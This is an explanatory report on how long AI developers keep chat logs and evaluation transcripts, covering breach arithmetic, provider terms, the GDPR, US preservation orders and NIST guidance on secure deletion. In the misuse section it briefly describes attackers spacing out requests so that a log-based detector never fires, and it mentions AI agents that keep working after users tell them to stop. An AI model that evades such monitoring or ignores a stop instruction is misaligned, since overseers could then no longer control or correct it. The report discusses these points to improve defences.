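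Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the outlet's researchers found a publicly accessible storage container on 2 August 2026 at 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The container held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, most of them images, video and audio. The 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1 per cent of the files but were probably the most sensitive part. Some included birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Another 26,000 archives contained conversations and the files users had attached.

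One of 302.ai's business customers had used the service to answer questions from its own customers, who may never have heard of 302.ai or agreed to let it keep their messages. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the data, but somebody could have. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the chat logs came to around 500 gigabytes, which would take less than an hour and a half to copy at 100 megabytes per second.

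Although one company seems to have stored its data more carefully than the other, both kept the text that users typed, which held most of the danger. Cybernews thinks that users probably supplied the personal details themselves, in which case deleting a name field would have left many of the addresses in place.

The worst arrangement is to store the text of conversations by user. A researcher found that the app Chat & Ask AI had left about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people exposed, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. The messages included requests for help with suicide notes, and the database linked each full history to its user. The app sent questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stored the conversations itself, so its copies would have remained however quickly those developers deleted theirs.

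These cases can't prove how much harm a shorter retention period prevents. TechRadar reports that it is still unknown when 302.ai began collecting the data and how long the container was open. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a breach that exposes three weeks of scores without names rarely makes the news. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar companies with different retention periods, or counting the stolen records that the company no longer needed.

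### The arithmetic of a time limit

In the absence of such a study, an invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. A developer creates 50,000 evaluation transcripts a week, or about 7,143 a day. An intruder gets in, copies everything in the store, and goes on copying new transcripts for a dwell time of 30 days. The number of transcripts the intruder gets is:

Transcripts seen = daily transcripts × (retention period in days + dwell time in days)

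The table applies this to three retention periods and compares them with three years of keeping everything.

| Retention | In the store when the intruder arrives | Seen in 30 days | Saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion for three years | 7.8 million | 8.01 million | |
| 90 days | 643,000 | 857,000 | 7.16 million |
| 30 days | 214,000 | 429,000 | 429,000 |
| Immediate deletion | 0 | 214,000 | 214,000 |

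The 90-day limit protects 89 per cent of the transcripts that the intruder would otherwise have seen. Shortening it to 30 days protects only another 5 per cent of the original total, and deleting everything immediately protects less than a further 3 per cent. Yet researchers will mind these later steps most, since people mostly use transcripts in the weeks after a test. Each day of retention adds 7,143 transcripts to those a breach would expose, but researchers would miss the eightieth day much less than the third.

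Deletion cannot bring the loss below 214,000 transcripts, because the intruder sees those as the system creates them. Only a shorter dwell time can reduce that number. In this formula, cutting dwell time by a day helps exactly as much as cutting retention by a day. With a 30-day limit, finding the intruder after ten days rather than thirty reduces the loss from 429,000 to 286,000. Cutting retention to ten days instead would have the same effect. A developer that already deletes after a month may therefore gain more by spending any additional money on detection. The container at 302.ai was still open on 2 August, and Cybernews did not see it closed until 8 September, 37 days later. Even under a 30-day limit, someone who found it on 2 August could have collected 67 days' worth of data.

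An intruder who copies the store once and leaves gets only the amount shown in the second column, so immediate deletion reduces the loss from such a theft to nearly nothing. However, a shorter retention period doesn't give defenders more time to stop the copying. At 20 kilobytes each, 7.8 million transcripts come to 156 gigabytes, which takes 26 minutes to copy at the speed used earlier. Copying 90 days' worth takes about two minutes, and few security teams would stop either theft in time.

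Like the earlier harm formula, the count doesn't account for some items being much more dangerous than others. The developer should set a separate, shorter limit for any transcripts containing a model's full answers about biological weapons before debating whether to keep everything else for 60 or 90 days.

### The case for deleting and the case for keeping

The security writer Bruce Schneier called data a toxic asset in a 2016 essay. Storage is cheap, but the owner of the data also carries the risk of a breach. In the example, storing 156 gigabytes costs a few dollars a month. Suppose that the developer has a 10 per cent chance of a breach each year and that disclosing one transcript does $2 of harm on average. The expected harm is then $1.56 million a year from keeping 7.8 million transcripts, and about $129,000 from keeping 643,000. The old transcripts would have to be worth more than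 $1.4 million a year to justify keeping them. The $2 is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the expected harm from keeping the old transcripts is about $143,000 a year, far more than the storage bill.

One argument for keeping data is that it has uses whose value is hard to estimate, such as checking old results. Suppose a developer publishes a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a year later someone finds that the grading program marked some correct answers wrong. If the developer kept the transcripts, it can regrade them in an afternoon. Otherwise it has to run the model again with the same weights, settings and harness, and the answers may differ because a model's output is partly random. The 1 per cent sample is too small to regrade instead, since for a test of 2,000 questions it contains only 20 answers, too few to give a reliable score.

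That is a good reason to keep the transcripts behind published results, but not to keep every transcript. If 2 per cent of transcripts support a published claim, the developer has to keep 1,000 a week. After three years it has 156,000 transcripts instead of 7.8 million, and it can move most of them offline.

Misuse that unfolds slowly is a stronger reason to keep data, at least for customer logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also mentions AI agents that keep working after a user has told them to stop. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* similarly argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it immediately isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can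 involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. It adds that some cases involve stolen customer credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal traffic.

An attacker can evade detection by spreading requests over a longer period than the logs cover. Suppose a detector raises an alarm after ten related requests and an attacker sends one every five days. A 30-day log contains only six of them at a time, so the alarm never sounds. Catching this attacker would take about 50 days of logs, and one who knew that could slow down further. Slowing down also delays the attack, since forty requests at five-day intervals take more than six months.

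Much of this detection doesn't require the full text. To count related requests, the developer needs only an account identifier, a date and a category for each one. It could keep those for a year and delete the text after 30 days. The drawback is that a reviewer responding to an alert may need the deleted text to tell whether the user is a poisoner or a toxicologist. Some misuse can be detected without any text. Greig cites Google's incident responders on thieves who hijack a company's access to language models and run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A spending alert can catch that within hours.

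Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how much more misuse can be found by looking at a longer period. The argument for doing so is plausible, since a detector that checks one interaction at a time can't find a pattern across twenty. But without detection rates for periods such as 7, 30 and 90 days, outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is the right length.

Audits also require evidence, mostly about who did what. After a breach, the developer needs to know which files the intruder opened, and after an accident with an AI agent, which commands the agent ran. Access logs show who opened which files and contain little that a thief could use. The developer should keep them longer than the data they describe, and longer than an intruder could plausibly go undetected. If access logs are deleted after 30 days and the intruder arrived 60 days ago, the remaining logs won't show how the intruder got in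 or what happened in the first month. A developer that deletes transcripts after 90 days might reasonably keep the record of who read them for two years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both normally limit data retention to 30 days for business customers who use their models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The table compares OpenAI's API terms from November 2026 with Anthropic's general terms for business customers from June.

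| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API requests and replies | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations that the customer saves | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Content linked to misuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |

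Some data may be kept for much longer than a provider's standard retention period. OpenAI stores the output of its main API for at least 30 days unless the customer changes a setting, but some other features keep data until the customer deletes it. A business that relies on the 30-day figure could build up years of files without noticing. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a five-year retention period for feedback. An employee who clicks the thumbs-down button on a bad answer may not realise that this keeps the related data for far longer than usual.

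Chats kept longer because of suspected misuse can make up a substantial share of stored data. Suppose a developer deletes ordinary chats after 30 days but keeps the 1 per cent that its classifiers flag for two years. The flagged chats then make up about a fifth of all stored chats. They are also likely to cause the most harm if leaked, since they include dangerous requests as well as innocent but intimate conversations that a classifier misread. Anthropic keeps classifier scores longer than chat text, which is a sensible use of summaries because a score reveals much less than the chat it came from.

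Members of the public get different terms. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a form that does not identify them. Deleting the chat keeps it out of future training, but the user cannot remove it from training runs already under way or from finished models, which are derived copies of the data.

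Some business customers have an agreement for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Even under such an agreement, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, may hold encrypted data from recent prompts on its processors for up to 24 hours, and warns that some features store content. Data that the model sends to an outside service falls under that service's rules.

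These agreements came under pressure when the models became more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required 30 days' data retention from business customers using them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that regulated firms like banks and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

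On 19 August OpenAI announced a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, it sends OpenAI only limited information, such as the risk's category and severity. Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff.

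As The Stack points out, customers under Anthropic's new system still have to store data for monitoring. The data moves from the developer to the customer, and whether that reduces the harm depends on who guards it better. Suppose one central store holds 100 customers' logs and has a 1 per cent chance of being breached each year. Moving the logs into 100 separate stores, each with the same 1 per cent chance, leaves the expected loss at one customer's logs a year. A breach of one store would expose only that customer's logs, but the chance of at least one breach a year rises to about 63 per cent if the risks are independent. They may not be, because the developer's monitoring system needs some way to read all 100 stores, and an intruder who took over that system might be able to read them too.

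Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and, in the meantime, gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An Amazon announcement reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* says this interim arrangement covers internal use until 31 December 2026. For other users of Fable 5.1 on Amazon's service, Amazon keeps the prompts and replies so that people can review them for safety, so the developer's list of data holders has to include Amazon.

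Anthropic argued that it needed 30 days of data to detect serious misuse, but agreed to do without it for several months for some customers. The most likely explanation is that it considers large, identifiable businesses a low risk and did not want to lose them to OpenAI. This exception doesn't refute the argument about slow misuse, since a stolen account at a bank is as useful to an attacker as any other. But it suggests that a developer can set retention by customer and by model, with longer periods where it knows least about the users. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It may keep the content its classifiers flag, and have people read it, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

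### A sample schedule

A retention schedule uses these arguments to set how long to keep each class of data, with one line per class. The periods below are invented starting points for a large developer, and the owner of each class should expect to change them.

| Class of data | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation transcripts | 90 days; scores and a 1 per cent sample for 3 years | Most regrading happens soon after a run, and scores are enough for later comparisons |
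| Transcripts behind published results | 3 years, offline after 90 days | Outsiders may challenge the result |
| Hazardous test items | While the test is in use, with a review every 6 months | Experts would have to rewrite them, but a retired test is useful mainly to a thief |
| Transcripts of hazardous tests | 30 days after a reviewer approves the scores | They contain the model's answers as well as the questions |
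| Design documents | While the method is in use, then 1 year offline | Engineers need them for maintenance, and a thief may still want them after that |
| Staff chat | 90 days | Important decisions belong in a document with an owner |
| Customer logs | 30 days; confirmed misuse until the case closes, at most 2 years | Some misuse takes weeks to show, and customers suffer most from a leak |

Some rows conflict. If a published result comes from a hazardous test, its transcripts fall under both the 30-day and the three-year retention periods. The developer could keep them offline for three years under two people's control, or delete them after 30 days and publish the result with a note that nobody will be able to regrade it. It should decide before the test starts, while it can still set the harness to save less.

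The developer can check a proposed retention period against its access logs. If 98 of every 100 transcripts that people open are less than 60 days old, a 90-day limit would rarely get in the way. The developer should still find out why people opened the older ones, because some may have been needed for a serious investigation. If old transcripts do turn out to matter, a narrow exception is usually better than keeping everything longer.

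A limit that is too short can make matters worse, because researchers who expect to lose their data will save private copies. If one researcher secretly saves every transcript to a laptop for three years, the laptop will hold 7.8 million transcripts, while the guarded store, with its official 30-day limit, will hold 214,000. The developer can make this less likely by warning data owners two weeks before deletion and giving them an easy way to ask for more time. Each extension needs a reason, a named person and a new date, so that it expires even if everyone forgets about it.

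Deletion programs also fail silently, because nobody complains that old files are still there. A simple check is a daily report of the age of the oldest item in each store. If the limit is 90 days and the oldest transcript is 97 days old, deletion stopped a week ago. If nobody notices for a year, the store grows from 643,000 transcripts to 3.25 million. The report should list items under a legal hold separately, and the program should be able to skip them while deleting the rest.

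## Legal duties to keep records and to delete them

A developer can't freely choose every period in its retention schedule. Data protection law limits how long it may keep information about people, other laws set minimum periods for some safety records, and a lawsuit can stop deletion altogether. Most of these duties apply to different material, so a developer that sorts its data carefully can usually comply with all of them. Complying is harder when two rules apply to the same chat log.

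### Rules that require deletion

The central European rule is Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers information about identifiable people. A company may collect such information only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The article also requires data minimisation, and its storage limitation rule lets the company keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. The company must tell people the purpose when it obtains their data, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*. A developer that finds a forgotten archive of chats therefore can't freely put it to a new use.

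Article 5 of the GDPR doesn't set a retention period in days, but it makes the company responsible for showing that it complies, so a developer that keeps chats for 30 days needs a reason for choosing 30 rather than 10. This duty still applies after names are replaced with random identifiers if the developer can link the identifiers to people. A transcript of a model answering chemistry questions usually contains no personal data, in which case the GDPR doesn't limit how long the developer keeps it.

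The US has no general federal law of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has treated keeping data too long as a wrong in itself. It did so in a case against Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities and other organisations, after an intruder took large amounts of Blackbaud customers' unencrypted sensitive data. HIPAA Journal lists unfair data retention among the allegations, separately from unfair security practices. The FTC (2024) also alleged that Blackbaud waited nearly two months to notify its customers and then misled consumers about how much the intruder had taken.

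The FTC's final order requires Blackbaud to delete data that it no longer needs for its services and to adopt a retention schedule. When the FTC proposed the order, it said the schedule must state why personal data is kept and when it will be deleted. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *FTC’s Proposed Settlement with Blackbaud Requires Data Deletion and Data Governance*, adds that the proposal gave Blackbaud 90 days to delete the data and required it to publish the schedule on its website.

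Blackbaud settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the order binds only Blackbaud. Still, an AI developer that loses old customer logs in a breach should expect the FTC to ask why it had kept them. The order also forbids Blackbaud from misrepresenting its retention policies. A developer that advertises a 30-day retention limit could face a similar complaint if its deletion program had stopped running months earlier without anyone noticing.

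### Record periods in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts its main record-keeping duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 18 requires them to keep documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Other laws, data protection law in particular, can change that period, so a provider can't treat the six months as permission to keep everything users typed. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the group of high-risk systems. A developer that only supplies the underlying model is not automatically the provider of a high-risk system.

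Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can also sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, they must also keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, integration into larger systems, evaluations and safety measures.

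The ten-year rule covers descriptions of evaluations, including results and strategies, and does not mention raw transcripts. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the code sets no retention period for those records. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the duty as keeping detailed records of safety and risk management activities for ten years. That is broader than the code's wording, and a developer that relied on the summary might keep far more than it has to.

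The two US state laws are narrower. Both let developers redact parts of the safety documents they must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that do this to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act has the same rule, now in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Neither law specifies when the five years start, so the cautious choice is to count from the document's latest publication.

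| Rule | What the developer must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | 6 months, unless other law sets a different period |
| European Commission code, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
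| European Commission code, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years |

Older guides to the New York law may give a much stricter rule. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They had to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced that text with the present one. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New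 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A developer that signs the European code would have to change the sample schedule in the previous section. That schedule deletes design documents a year after the method goes out of use, which may be years too early for the description of the architecture. Engineers could write one description for the record, store it offline with the strong protection it still needs, and then delete their working papers on the normal date.

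Deletion schedules also need an exception for incidents. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, signatories must normally send a first report within five days of learning that it was involved. The final report is due up to 60 days after they resolve the incident, and it must analyse the cause, including the inputs that led to the model's outputs. A 30-day log will have expired by then, so signatories have to copy the relevant entries into the incident file at the start. The file rarely needs the names of uninvolved users, and leaving them out makes it easier to reconcile keeping the file for five years with the GDPR.

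### Legal holds and lost evidence

In the US, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. A letter threatening a claim may be enough to trigger it, as may an internal report of an accident that has injured someone, but the general possibility of a lawsuit is not enough. Once the duty begins, the company must suspend deletion of material likely to be relevant, including material that suppliers hold on its behalf.

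US inquiries into AI developers became public in September 2026. A developer that has received a demand for documents, or has good reason to expect one, should already have stopped deleting whatever the inquiry is likely to cover. News of an inquiry into a competitor is a weaker reason to suspend deletion, and the developer's lawyers should record why they did or didn't do so.

A legal hold should cover only the records relevant to the dispute. If a customer claimed that a model gave dangerous advice in March, the developer would keep that customer's chats, the version of the model involved, its safety tests and the messages of the staff who approved it. The developer could continue deleting other customers' chats, unless the claim was about a fault that also affected those customers. The hold notice should name the person who can lift the hold, and the systems and dates it covers, so that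 an engineer can add the exception to the deletion program.

If electronic evidence disappears anyway, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs how a federal court may respond. The rule applies only if the company had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. A careless company can therefore avoid court measures under the rule if a backup survives. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.

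A judge can impose the severe penalties only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company. These penalties are unlikely if an engineer forgets to add one chat system to a legal hold, but possible if a manager shortens how long chats are kept after reading the complaint.

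Letting individual employees decide which records to keep is dangerous. Google let staff choose whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours, even when a legal hold applied. In a case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve those chats. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

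Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, a person who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The statute also covers acts in contemplation of an investigation that has not yet begun. Routine deletion under a schedule lacks the necessary intent, but running the same command early to keep a file from an agency can be criminal. The statute applies to individuals, so an employee told to do this has a personal reason to refuse.

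### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a promise to delete. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the model used their work, but OpenAI was still deleting chats under its usual rules, normally within 30 days of a user's request. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

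On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI told its users that this affected the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. The order did not cover the versions for large businesses and universities. It also did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

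OpenAI objected that the publishers were only speculating about what the deleted chats contained. It also argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users and would take a lot of engineering work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI put the preserved logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. This reduced the risk of a breach, but OpenAI was still keeping chats that users had asked it to delete.

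OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement Judge Wang approved the following month. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The order had run for 136 days, so a developer that normally keeps every log for 30 days would hold 166 days' worth by the end of such an order, about five and a half times its usual store.

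In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the publishers wanted 120 million, but it later asked to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It claimed that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. The judges interpreted relevance more broadly because chats without copied text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

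The 20 million chats were a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. They could not include anything OpenAI had permanently deleted before it drew the sample. Early deletion therefore protects users from later disclosure only if the developer finishes it before a duty to preserve begins. For example, a chat that a user deleted in late April 2025 could still be in OpenAI's systems on 13 May, when the order stopped its removal.

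Developers should include the legal exception when they promise to delete data. "We delete your chats within 30 days, unless the law requires us to keep them" is less reassuring than an unconditional promise, but it is true. Developers should also be able to separate the data they must preserve from the rest by product, country and date. A developer that can't may have to preserve everything, and will have trouble persuading a judge that a narrower order would work.

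### When deletion hides wrongdoing

The publishers' worry about missing logs also applies to safety records, because a developer could use data minimisation to get rid of evidence against itself. For example, a team might weaken a safety test in February so that a model can launch in March, and an engineer might report this in September. Under the sample schedule, the developer would have deleted the best evidence, the staff chat and most of the transcripts, months earlier without breaking its retention policy. The regulator would find only the scores, a 1 per cent sample and a description written by the team under suspicion.

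The sample might help if the problem was widespread. If 300 transcripts reveal the weakened test, a random 1 per cent sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 do, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. A single odd transcript would also be weak evidence of what the team intended, and the team's messages would have shown that more clearly.

Whistleblower laws only partly solve this. California bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A New York State Senate print of the earlier RAISE bill also protected employees and required annual audits by outsiders with access to unredacted material. The amended act contains neither measure, and its list of violations that carry a penalty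 doesn't include failing to keep unredacted information.

These protections don't preserve documents. An employee who expects evidence to be deleted may take a copy home, which the security team can't easily distinguish from theft. Employees need a way to have material preserved without taking it themselves or alerting their manager.

A fixed schedule is the first safeguard, because a program that deletes every team's chats at 90 days does so whether or not they are embarrassing. In 2001, as an official inquiry approached, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron after colleagues had reminded them of the firm's retention policy. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. The Court observed that such policies are common and that managers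 may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid one. Even so, suddenly enforcing an old policy looks suspicious, so the developer should enforce its schedule at all times.

The developer should also record the reason for each retention period and every later change, and keep those reasons longer than the data. An auditor can then compare the date of a change with the dates of complaints. If the real reason for a shorter limit is that the messages would look bad in court, the company should keep the messages rather than invent another reason. Signatories of the European code already have to keep track of key decisions. But a formal record written for a regulator will reveal less than the chat in which people argued about the decision, so there is a good case for keeping the messages of the few people who approve a launch well beyond 90 days.

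Someone independent of the teams should have the power to stop a deletion, but not to order one, because a deletion, unlike a hold, can't be reversed. In the earlier example of 50,000 transcripts a week, an unnecessary two-week hold would leave 100,000 extra transcripts exposed temporarily. This person should receive the same advance notices of deletion as the data owners and take confidential requests from employees. They should report to the board, so that the head of a team under suspicion can't dismiss them. Each hold needs an expiry date, like any other extension.

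Records that are both dangerous and important can go into a sealed archive, an encrypted offline store that nobody can open alone. The developer, an outside law firm and an auditor might each hold part of the key, and any two parts would open it. If the auditor also has a hash of the contents, a later investigator can check that nobody has altered them. The law firm should keep a second encrypted copy, because otherwise the developer could destroy the evidence by wiping the disk. The same archive can hold the forensic copies that investigators make during a breach.

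A court can order the keyholders to open a sealed archive, and the GDPR still applies to any personal data in it. The developer should seal only what a future investigation would plausibly need, remove the names of bystanders and set a destruction date at the start. A second keyholder must confirm the destruction when that date arrives.

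## Deleting data so that it cannot be recovered

When a retention period ends and no legal duty requires keeping the data, the developer still has to make it unreadable. An ordinary delete command rarely does so. It is designed to free space quickly and let people undo mistakes, and doing either leaves data behind.

### What an ordinary delete leaves behind

A computer stores a file's contents in blocks and keeps pointers that show which blocks belong to which file. Deleting the file removes the pointers and marks the blocks as free. The contents remain until the computer writes something else over them, which may take a minute or several years. Until then, anyone with cheap recovery software may be able to read them.

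Overwriting the blocks solves this on a magnetic disk but not on a solid-state drive. The memory cells in a solid-state drive wear out, so the drive spreads its writes over all of them. When a program overwrites a file, the drive usually puts the new contents in different cells, and the old contents survive for a while. The drive also has spare cells that programs can't address. The public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can reach only 900. A program that overwrites everything it can reach may still leave data in the other 124 gigabytes, which is enough room for 6.2 million of the 20-kilobyte transcripts in the earlier example.

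Storage systems also make copies that the user never sees. A snapshot preserves a disk as it was at one moment. If an engineer deletes a transcript on Tuesday, Monday's snapshot still refers to the blocks that held it, so the system keeps them. Some services keep old versions of every file, and a delete command only hides the latest version. Replicas, the live copies in other data centres, normally receive a deletion within seconds. But a replica that was offline at the time can miss the deletion, and in some databases it may copy the deleted record back to the others when it reconnects.

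If a developer restores a backup from 25 days ago after a system failure, everything it deleted in those 25 days comes back. The developer should keep a list of the identifiers of deleted items and use it to delete them again from any restored system before staff can use that system. It should keep the list for longer than its oldest backup, and the list should contain random identifiers rather than file names, which can reveal a lot by themselves.

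### NIST's three grades

In September 2025, NIST published the final version of Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, its guideline on sanitisation, which replaced a 2014 version. It treats sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The effort a thief would make depends on what the data is worth, so the guideline has three grades of sanitisation. The table gives the July draft's definitions, with examples for an AI developer.

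| Grade | Method | What it should withstand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite all the space a user can address, or reset the device | Simple recovery through the normal interface | A laptop with routine files that passes to a colleague |
| Purge | Use a command that erases the whole device, or destroy the encryption key | The best laboratory techniques | Rented cloud storage, or a drive from a test server that the developer will reuse |
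| Destroy | Burn, melt or break up the device | The best laboratory techniques, and nobody can use the device again | A failed drive that held hazardous tests |

A developer that has chosen a grade still has to choose a technique. Some old routines overwrite a disk many times with fixed patterns, in some cases 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. Degaussing, which wipes a disk with a strong magnetic field, does not reliably erase a solid-state drive, and existing equipment may not work on newer magnetic disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard would use shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small area. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave the rest of it readable in a laboratory.

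A developer that rents cloud storage can't use most of these techniques, because it has no physical access to the disks and a command to overwrite a file may write the new contents to a different disk. Only the provider can destroy the hardware, and it may not do so for years. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore think cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for such storage, and they want organisations to understand their options before storing sensitive data there.

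NIST has removed most of its instructions for particular devices and now refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, from an engineers' association. The part of that series on cloud and virtual storage is still under development, according to SNIA, a storage industry trade association. If a provider says only that it follows "NIST 800-88", the developer therefore learns little about how it erases customers' files. The developer has to ask which grade and technique the provider uses, and whether they apply to replicas and backups.

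### Cryptographic erasure step by step

Cryptographic erasure replaces deleting a large amount of data with deleting a small key. Overwriting a 20-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours. Destroying a 32-byte key normally takes a fraction of a second, and the encrypted data can stay where it is.

To prepare for later deletion, the developer generates a random data key for each new dataset and encrypts the data with it before writing anything to storage. The developer then encrypts the data key with a second key, called the master key. The master key stays inside a key service, a hardened system that performs encryption for other programs without releasing the key. The developer stores the encrypted data key and wipes the unencrypted copy from memory once the job ends.

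A program that needs the dataset sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks that the program has permission, then decrypts the data key and returns it. The program uses the decrypted key to read the data. The service can log each request, which later helps to show who could read which data.

To erase the dataset, the developer destroys every copy of either the dataset's data key or the master key that protects the data key. Destroying either key is enough because the data can't be read without both, unless somebody has kept a readable copy of the data key. The developer then tries to decrypt a piece of the stored data and records that the attempt failed.

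The method depends on several conditions that the developer must meet from the first day:

- The data was encrypted before it reached storage. If a team turns encryption on in March, blocks written in February may still contain readable text. Chandramouli and Hibbard reject the method for such a device, and also where nobody knows what it held before.
- No copy of the key exists outside the developer's control. Some companies place keys with a third party for safekeeping, called escrow, and engineers sometimes export one to move data between clouds. Any such copy can reverse the erasure.
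- The key came from a sound source of randomness. A proper 256-bit key is far beyond guessing. But if a faulty generator could produce only 4.3 billion different keys, a computer testing a million per second would try them all in 72 minutes.
- No readable copy of the data remains. The overflow memory on an evaluation server, a downloaded spreadsheet and a slide all survive the destruction of the key.

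Hardware with built-in encryption can fail in less obvious ways. Chandramouli and Hibbard show what a manufacturer ought to disclose by giving a sample statement for an imaginary drive. The drive keeps its device logs after erasure. If it finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite the spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. A buyer should ask what a real drive does in the same situation. Software encryption is often less certain than hardware encryption, since it may keep keys in ordinary files. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend adding another sanitisation method when using software encryption, unless the organisation is confident that it has protected the keys and can destroy every copy.

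### Data that a thief already has

Cryptographic erasure, unlike every other form of deletion, can work on copies the developer can no longer reach. If a thief took an encrypted backup in March and never got the key, destroying the key in June makes the stolen backup permanently useless. In the formula from the first section, this reduces v, the harm from disclosure, after the theft. That harm was already low while the thief had no key, but the thief could have come back to steal the key.

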